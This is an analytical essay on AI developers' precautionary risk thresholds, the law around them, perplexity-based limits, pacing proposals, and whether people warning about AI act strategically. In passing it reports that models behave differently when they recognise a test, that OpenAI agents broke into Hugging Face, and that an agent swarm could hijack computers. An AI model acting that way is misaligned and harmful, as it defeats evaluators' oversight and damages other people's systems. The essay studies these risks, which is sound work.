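| July 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology | Treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution |
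| February 2026 | OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out for GPT-6 Astra |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |

In May 2025 Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. A company that follows this standard acts unless it can rule out danger, so it sounds the alarm at a much lower probability than a company that waits for proof. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the probability behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell how low it was.

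Acting without proof makes more sense when tests are unreliable. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Its test catches 90% of the models that have crossed and wrongly flags 10% of those that haven't. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

If the test catches only 60% of dangerous models, the same clean result leaves a 16% chance that the model is dangerous. A company with an action threshold of 10% should then put safeguards in place even though its test found nothing.

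Tests may well get worse in this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them and current auditing methods to degrade further, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If a model behaves differently during a test, the result can understate its capabilities.

### Early alarms and false alarms

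We can't calculate a false-alarm ratio for these triggers. A flood warning can be checked against whether the flood came, but nobody has run the experiment that would show whether Claude Opus 4 could have helped a novice make a weapon, and the safeguards were meant to prevent the misuse that would have shown it. Only OpenAI's August statement was followed by a verdict on the same model, which came within a month.

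Because the field moves so fast, an alarm is better judged by how early it came. If models keep improving, one will eventually cross the threshold, and a precaution that was unnecessary in May may be essential by the following spring. Anthropic's CB-1 level resembles the threshold it was concerned about in 2025. If the two are equivalent, Anthropic's first alarm was at most 16 months early.

To compare the losses from early and late alarms, suppose a developer's models will cross a capability threshold within the next ten months, with every date equally likely. The chance that they have already crossed it then rises by ten percentage points a month. After the crossing, each month without safeguards does society an average of 20 in harm. Safeguards prevent all of this harm and cost 2 a month, so society's action threshold is 2/20, or 10%.

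| Safeguards start when the chance of having crossed reaches | Average months too early | Average months too late | Cost to society compared with perfect timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.05 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 4.05 | 73 |

The developer that acts at 10% is right to do so, even though it will usually be early, by about four months on average. Nine times in ten, the model won't yet have crossed the threshold when the safeguards start.

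This supports a cost-loss reading of precautionary triggers, in which the developer accepts false alarms in exchange for protection. Unlike the siren contractor, who lost nothing from his false alarms, the developer bears much of the burden itself. Its engineers have to build the safeguards, its release may be late, and its filters block some customers' legitimate questions. A company that activates its own safeguards also has no council to persuade, so the obedience condition doesn't apply.

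But the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it would bear 4 of the 20 lost each month, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own action threshold would then be 2/4, or 50%, and it would act about four months later than society would like. A company that says it can't rule out a danger presumably thinks the danger is less than 50% likely. So either Anthropic and OpenAI expect to bear more of the harm than this, they care about harm to other people, or something else rewards them for acting early.

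The announcement could provide that reward. The safeguards are an internal decision, but the label is public. Regulators may conclude from it that the company is careful, and investors that its product is powerful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This may spread good behaviour, as he intends, but it also means that safety announcements can help Anthropic recruit.

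A developer rewarded in this way would trigger earlier than the cost-loss rule recommends, probably most often where the safeguards are least burdensome. The Critical level is a better test than the High ones because it carries much heavier duties. OpenAI still said in August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, but this was only weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when few people would have believed a denial. The record is consistent with an honest cost-loss choice that also brought some reputational benefit, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to the decision. If companies published the probability behind each decision, outsiders could at least look for the lowest probability at which each company acted.

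### Changing the threshold

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge in version 3, which it adopted in February 2026, and would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3 also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safeguards.

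Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself unilaterally while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told the magazine that he understood the change but saw it as a bad sign for how well the world is preparing. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

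The company's reasoning matches the example of two racing laboratories, in which a rival that kept racing raised a laboratory's threshold for acting from 20% to 60%. A pledge to act at 20% whatever the rival does is worth making only if something holds the laboratory to it between 20% and 60%, where it will want to break the pledge. Only Anthropic's own board and its reputation held it to its pledge.

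The new policy is easier to believe than the old one because it requires only what Anthropic would want to do anyway, but for the same reason it is worth less as a promise. Like the regional flood agency, Anthropic needs no binding promise as long as its interests match its audience's, and they match only while it is ahead or its rivals are also being careful.

Anthropic changed its rule in public, where critics could object, whereas the contractor was tempted to depart from the rule secretly. In the persuasion model, a sender can announce a new rule before each occasion without harming trust, provided he hasn't yet seen the evidence for that occasion. AI developers rarely meet this condition, because evidence about the next model accumulates all the time and they can see when it is approaching a threshold.

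A smaller revision in May 2025 shows the problem better. About a week before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet to exclude theft by some insiders who work with the systems that hold the model. Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, pointed out the timing. Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, and insiders of that kind are very hard to stop. But the company was about to launch the first model to need the standard, so it must have known roughly what the old wording would require.

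OpenAI has written a similar escape clause into its rule. Under the April 2025 framework, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Announcing the exception in advance is more honest than introducing it later, but the people who would judge whether the conditions hold would also gain from relaxing the requirements.

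### Thresholds in law

The law can hold a company to its own rule or replace that rule with one the company doesn't write. California does more to hold companies to their own rules, while the European Union does more to replace those rules.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can plan their training compute before training starts, and outsiders can roughly estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

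The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties stand, and the developer must wait at least six months to request a reassessment. Because the alarm is on by default, a company with good evidence of safety has a reason to show it, and no company gains by staying silent. The flood council's rule of accepting only sealed gauge records had the same effect. Regulators would learn much less if they had to prove danger before any duty applied.

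Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and it becomes cruder as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach a given ability. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about a ninth of that two years later, and would escape the duties despite being just as capable. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more ordinary models cross the threshold. The Act lets the Commission adjust the figure, but raising it would miss more dangerous models and lowering it would cause more false alarms. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would instead cover models with capabilities strong enough to pose catastrophic risks, with added thresholds for revenue and spending to capture very large developers. This is a more direct measure of danger, but it again raises the question of who judges whether a capability is strong enough.

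California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that New York's RAISE Act also uses a $500 million threshold, and that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden in practice.

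A large developer in California must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it does. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law lets the company set its own thresholds but makes departing from them a violation, which is very close to what Bayesian persuasion means by commitment.

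Commitment alone doesn't guarantee that the public gains. The contractor and the hoteliers both kept to their rules, and the town was no better off than with no siren. A developer that writes an undemanding framework can still comply fully with California's law, and it can loosen the framework as long as it explains why. The penalty is also small. The maximum fine for one violation is less than one day's revenue (about $1.4 million) for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

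A company can also keep its strictest promises out of the law's reach. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for Senate Bill 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and argues that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another for real use. The reason may be innocent, because a company that could be fined for breaking any sentence will promise less in the legal text. Either way, the state can enforce the compliance document, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains closer to a voluntary pledge.

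### Pachocki's perplexity limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed a threshold that needs no judgement about what a model might help people do. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average, over the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better prediction gives a lower score.

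Free Press Journal lists the scores that OpenAI published. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, each score corresponds to a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
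| An upgraded model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Next models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at scores below 0.8. Pachocki says nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

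He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One milestone for crossing them could be a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning. An ordinary capability threshold fails if nobody thought of the danger in advance, but a perplexity limit would still apply because it isn't tied to a particular danger.

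A perplexity limit would also miss advances made after the first stage of training, a weakness Pachocki himself lists in Mint's *Explained*. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its score. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although almost three years separate them. A limit set just past GPT-4's score would not have been crossed when reasoning models arrived. He still considers perplexity highly useful, and quotes a METR employee who thinks it a much better measure than computing power, because so much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

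Comparing companies is harder. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 800 tokens and scores 1.0. Both totals come to 800, so the models predict the text equally well, but a limit of 0.9 would stop only the first. Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct for how each model splits the text, but it wouldn't remove the differences between test texts or stop a company from choosing a text that resembles its training data.

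According to TechCrunch, as cited in a report on OpenAI's proposals, OpenAI calculates its scores with its own code, and outsiders can't verify them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind warn that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. An independent body could help by running every company's model on the same secret text, so that outsiders could check the perplexity scores.

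Pachocki's proposal is not yet an alarm rule because it lacks the details that would let a company keep or break it. He named no first limit or date. According to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check it.

### Limits that move and a fixed wait

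Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. They give no numerical limits, but say the first should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They add that the limits could move as safeguards improve and people's own abilities grow.

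Better safeguards justify higher limits, so a limit can reasonably move with confidence in the safeguards. It becomes weak if the developers decide when confidence has risen. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far AI goes beyond human intelligence, but they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

Their argument for acting together is stronger. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. In the race example, each laboratory was more willing to act once its rival had acted. A common limit could have the same effect on real companies if each could see that the others were keeping to it.

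Amodei published his own proposals on the same day. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. He now wants a law under which a qualified agency sets capability thresholds, and regulators can block the training or release of models that pass them without matching progress in safety. His essay proposes no threshold values either, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But it would separate whoever sets the thresholds from the companies that have to stop at them, as Japan does with its earthquake criteria.

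He also suggests barring companies from using a much more capable model to develop the next generation for the first 60 to 90 days after training it, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic has begun an experimental version, a 14-day wait after it trains each new model, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

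The 14-day wait applies to safe and dangerous models alike, whatever their test results, so outsiders can't infer from it which kind a new model is, and the company has no evidence to distort. The legal version would require someone to judge what counts as "much more capable", which brings back some of the difficulty of the capability thresholds. The wait also protects people only if it is long enough for staff to find a serious problem and they would act on what they found.

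Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei calls this substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the delay and the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first. The February policy would have allowed Anthropic to continue unless it had a significant lead, so if Amodei is right that the gap is this small, the company did more than the policy appears to require.

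The delay is better evidence of concern than a statement would be, because it is expensive, but it doesn't bind Anthropic next time. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but gives no criterion for reaching that conclusion.

A waiting period is at least easy to check, because it depends on when training ended and when researchers first used the model to work on the next one. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have the same kind of access as employees, and they could confirm both dates. Mowshowitz thinks the companies haven't fully kept this promise in practice, since they also have trade secrets to protect.

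## Do people who warn about AI choose their thresholds strategically?

Most warnings people hear about AI come from individuals in essays, interviews and social media posts, rather than from a company's safety policy. Outsiders don't know how much evidence it took to make these individuals speak. On 8 September 2026, for example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views.

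Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems' aims with people's, backed him publicly. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. Many people took this as a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, but someone who believed it would have written the same thing.

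### What warners stand to gain or lose

Alarm can make a company look careful and its product look powerful, and it gives company leaders a say in writing the rules. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators suggested to the Associated Press that the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Alarm can also hurt a company. For example, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its stance on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies have published capability thresholds, but these apply to tests of their models, not to what their leaders say in essays and speeches.

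An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary and usually any unvested shares. One who speaks out and stays may damage their career or lower the value of shares that are about to go on sale. In return, either may gain attention, influence and a clearer conscience. Employees have no set rule for how worried they should be before they go public.

Campaigners need the danger to seem real to attract donations and volunteers. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. Independent researchers have less to gain from any one warning, and can look foolish if it comes to nothing. Some, such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argue that the real danger is already here, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Neither group usually says what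 evidence would reassure it.

Public evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute have no shares to sell, but they need companies to give them access to models. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that the institute didn't get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the government said the institute and Anthropic still worked closely together. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may get less access next time, and if it says nothing about a model, it may simply not have tested it. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works for a president who has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", so it has a reason to play danger down. Neither body appears to have published a trigger for a public alarm comparable to Japan's magnitude 7.0.

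### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When the warner speaks | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading threshold | On weaker evidence than the audience would act on if it saw it | More warnings when the audience becomes easier to move, even with no new evidence |
| Straight report | Whenever a small chance of a vast loss outweighs the cost of precautions | Probabilities well below 50%, which change with the evidence and not with the audience |
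| Marketing, or shaping regulation | When alarm helps the company | Warnings before fundraising, and requests for rules that hurt rivals more |
| Self-censorship | Only when the likely blame is bearable | Joint statements, and people who speak after leaving or after someone else has spoken |

The events of 2026 don't help much in choosing between the first two explanations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave people inside the companies new evidence of danger. By then the public had also become easier to alarm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that opinion on data centres turned hostile in February and March. Someone trying to persuade and someone reporting honestly would therefore both have warned more in September.

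Earlier resignations offer a little evidence that at least some people who warn about AI don't wait for a receptive public. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI a year later drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. All three said much the same as Coxon to audiences that were harder to persuade. Lichtenberg adds that the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he is more credible than they were. Repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true.

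### A small chance of a vast loss

Hubinger's figure means he thinks AI probably won't kill everyone in the next ten years, but the cost-loss rule shows why he might still warn. Suppose that slowing AI down would do society 1 unit of harm, that a catastrophe would do 1,000, and that slowing down would remove a tenth of the risk. If a catastrophe was otherwise coming, slowing down would prevent 100 units of harm on average, so the action threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore warn, even though they think there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe was coming.

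The threshold depends heavily on the cost of slowing down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argues that China would race ahead if American companies paused. If losing that race raised the cost from 1 to 20, the threshold would be 20%. Sacks and Hubinger could then agree that the risk is 10% and still honestly disagree about what to do.

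*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online essay, defends warners like Hubinger. A boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and after two visits without a wolf the villagers stop coming. If the boy's estimate was right both times, there was a 90% chance that no wolf would appear on either visit, so its absence was almost no evidence against him.

One reader objected that saying a wolf might come on any evening is different from shouting whenever there is a 5% chance that one is in the village now. Hubinger's figure is more like the first, because it is an estimate of the base rate. The public can't learn from it that this month is more dangerous than last month, as they should be able to from an alarm.

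Amodei's September essay is closer to an alarm, because he says he would have advised against slowing down earlier. He writes that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from a pause. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because it helps build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

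We would expect an honest reporter's message to vary with the evidence. But Amodei's commercial interests changed over the same period. Anthropic launched its first Claude model in early 2023, months after ChatGPT, and a freeze would have preserved OpenAI's lead. By September 2026, as Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the field, so a slowdown might preserve their lead.

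### The charge of fearmongering

Sacks has been making this accusation since at least October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was scaring people to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written in its own favour. He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging startups. According to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, Amodei replied that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by harming them. Lawfare reports that he has also pointed to the exemptions for smaller companies in the California and New York laws, though startups dispute their value.

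The accusation spread once the companies prepared for initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. In June 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus told AFP that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash, and the Stop AI movement called their commitments empty words, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. The talk of a slowdown did come close in time to the IPO preparations.

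| 2026 | Warnings | Share offerings |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic and OpenAI float an international slowdown | Both say they have filed confidential drafts |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | |
| September | Coxon resigns, and Amodei calls for slower progress | |
| 26 October | Anthropic lists its risks for investors | Anthropic files publicly |
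| 18–19 November | | Anthropic sells its shares and starts trading |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes legal limits | |

Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on 1 June. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its founders sold more than 23 million shares of their own, worth about $1.9 billion at that price. They have said they will give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but they are not obliged to.

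If a company's leaders warn about AI nearly every month, one of their warnings will come shortly before its share offering, whatever the date. Amodei had been working on AI risk since 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he published another warning after the company had raised the money. This weakens the argument from timing, but it doesn't rule out marketing, because a listed company's leaders still care about its share price. The offering also can't explain why employees of Google and Meta, which listed their shares years ago, signed the July letter.

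Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from current dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons that already kill people. Her criticism fits the marketing explanation, because a future danger embarrasses a company less than a present one. It fits Amodei's September essay less well, since he used a recent hack as evidence and mentioned similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

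Sacks's answer to the warnings is that the companies should stop. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he also wrote that they shouldn't ask for an exemption from competition law to "form a cartel". In effect, he is asking for a costly act instead of words. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, as in the example of the two racing laboratories, so a leader who was sincerely afraid might still keep going.

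Suppose that a company's leader would slow down alone 30% of the time if sincere and 5% of the time if insincere. Someone who initially thought the leader was 50% likely to be sincere would raise that to 86% after seeing the company slow down, and lower it to 42% after seeing it carry on. On these assumptions, carrying on is only weak evidence of bad faith.

The accusers also have motives. Sacks has invested in Facebook, whose parent company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and he serves a president who opposes new AI rules. He says politicians have a reason to amplify fear in an election season. They also have a reason to play it down if voters might blame them for the danger. Trump has said that talk of risks to humanity is designed to help China. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back.

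### Why worried people may say nothing

All these accusations assume that people warn too readily, but there is also evidence of the opposite. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected that if nothing happened, others would call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. The reluctance appeared with natural, technological and financial risks, in the United States and China, and among local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers. It was stronger when someone would be the only person warning, and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence for it.

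Anyone who warns about an unlikely risk should expect to look wrong. Suppose the blame for a false alarm is half as large as the credit for a correct one. A warner who cares only about her reputation speaks if the chance of being right, times the credit, exceeds the chance of being wrong, times the blame. She therefore stays silent about any risk below 33%. If society's action threshold is 1%, she will say nothing about risks between 1% and 33%, even though society would want to hear about them.

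Even if each researcher warns too rarely, the public can still hear too much alarm overall. Suppose that 60 researchers out of 100 put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 30 put it at 5% and 10 put it at 40%. Their average is about 6%. If they all follow the 33% rule, only the last 10 speak, and the public hears 40%. Each silent researcher has withheld a warning that society would have wanted, but the public still overestimates how worried researchers are on average.

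Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous warning systems for experts. In this example, such a system would produce ten times as many warnings and lower the average estimate from 40% to 6%. But anonymous warners have less reason to be honest, because their reputations aren't at stake, and outsiders can't tell whether they know anything. A trusted organization could reduce these problems by verifying the experts' identities without publishing their names.

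The 2026 record partly matches these findings. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counts 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, on the day the July letter came out. Two days later the number of verified signatures had reached 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). These signatories were not warning alone. Hubinger and two other safety researchers at Anthropic spoke up only after Coxon had. But people running a campaign would also organize joint letters and support each other's posts.

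The joint letter was also milder than what some of its supporters said on their own. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories wanted the American government to help develop tools for pacing AI, not to change the pace now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. The difference could come from caution, or just the compromises needed to get more than a thousand people to agree on a text.

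Caviola and colleagues' result shows what warners expect, but not how harshly the public judges them. It also applies less to company leaders, who can gain from alarm even if nothing happens. When a chief executive warns of catastrophe, staff who agree have less reason to fear looking alarmist.

### Talk without a published rule

Most warnings about AI are cheap talk, because the people who issue them haven't set a rule for when they would stay silent. The persuasion model therefore doesn't describe Coxon's post, Amodei's essays or the July letter. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He didn't say what would give him that confidence, so nobody can check whether he has kept the promise.

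Cheap talk can still inform an audience if the warner's interests depend on the facts in roughly the same way as the audience's, as the regional flood agency's did. An AI researcher who would gladly keep working if the technology were safe is in a similar position. A campaigner who would want a ban whatever the risk is more like the contractor, and the audience learns nothing from her alarm, even if she is right.

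AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule that would come closer to the persuasion model. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government would enforce a limit, for example less than 1% existential risk a month. The limit would need careful thought, because a company that stayed just under 1% a month for a year would run an 11% risk of catastrophe. Hubinger's 10% over ten years works out at 0.09% a month if spread evenly, and only 0.9% a month if it all fell in one year. The industry could therefore be about as dangerous as he thinks without any company breaking the rule.

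People don't always need to know a warner's motives to decide whether to act. Suppose a minister would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if the warnings were pure marketing and at 10% if they were well-informed reports. If her threshold for acting is below 1%, she should act either way, and if it is above 10%, she shouldn't act even if she is sure the warners are sincere. Their motives matter to her decision only if her threshold is between those two figures. Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister in Britain, seems to have reasoned like this in September. He wrote that the debate ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way.

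### What costly acts and awkward facts reveal

A warning is more believable if the warner gives something up to make it. Coxon left his job shortly before a record-breaking share offering, which suggests that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show that he was right. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes him as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for only four months.

A company's sacrifices are harder to interpret. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and told investors that this might have cost it revenue. But calling a model too dangerous to sell widely is also good advertising, so the net cost may be small. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes happens, but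 says that at other times the company doesn't do the right thing, or is forced into its choices in ways that aren't obvious. We can't infer a company's motives from a sacrifice it was forced to make.

Warnings that harm the person making them deserve more weight than warnings that help, but people can easily misjudge which kind a warning is. Anthropic's filing for its share offering devotes 93 pages to risks (97 by NDTV Profit's count), including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Listing risks protects a company, even though it looks like an admission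 against interest. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, and seldom over one that it included, so a company in that position will list almost anything.

Particular facts are more informative than the length of the list. Anthropic wrote in the filing that some models behaved differently when they seemed to recognize a test. That undermines the company's claim to test its models carefully, and outsiders with access could check whether the models behave this way. Nobody can check the 10% estimate in Hubinger's post, but whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence is a fact he was well placed to know. His employer had little reason to want it published, and could answer him by publishing a plan.

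Staff at AI companies often warn about unreleased models, so even if they are right, they may be unable to prove it to outsiders unless the company releases its evidence or lets someone in to check. Embedded evaluators are meant to do that checking. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This finding supports Coxon's concern about speed better than his resignation could, because METR measured the change from outside the company's chain of command. Investors may well have seen the same finding as good news.
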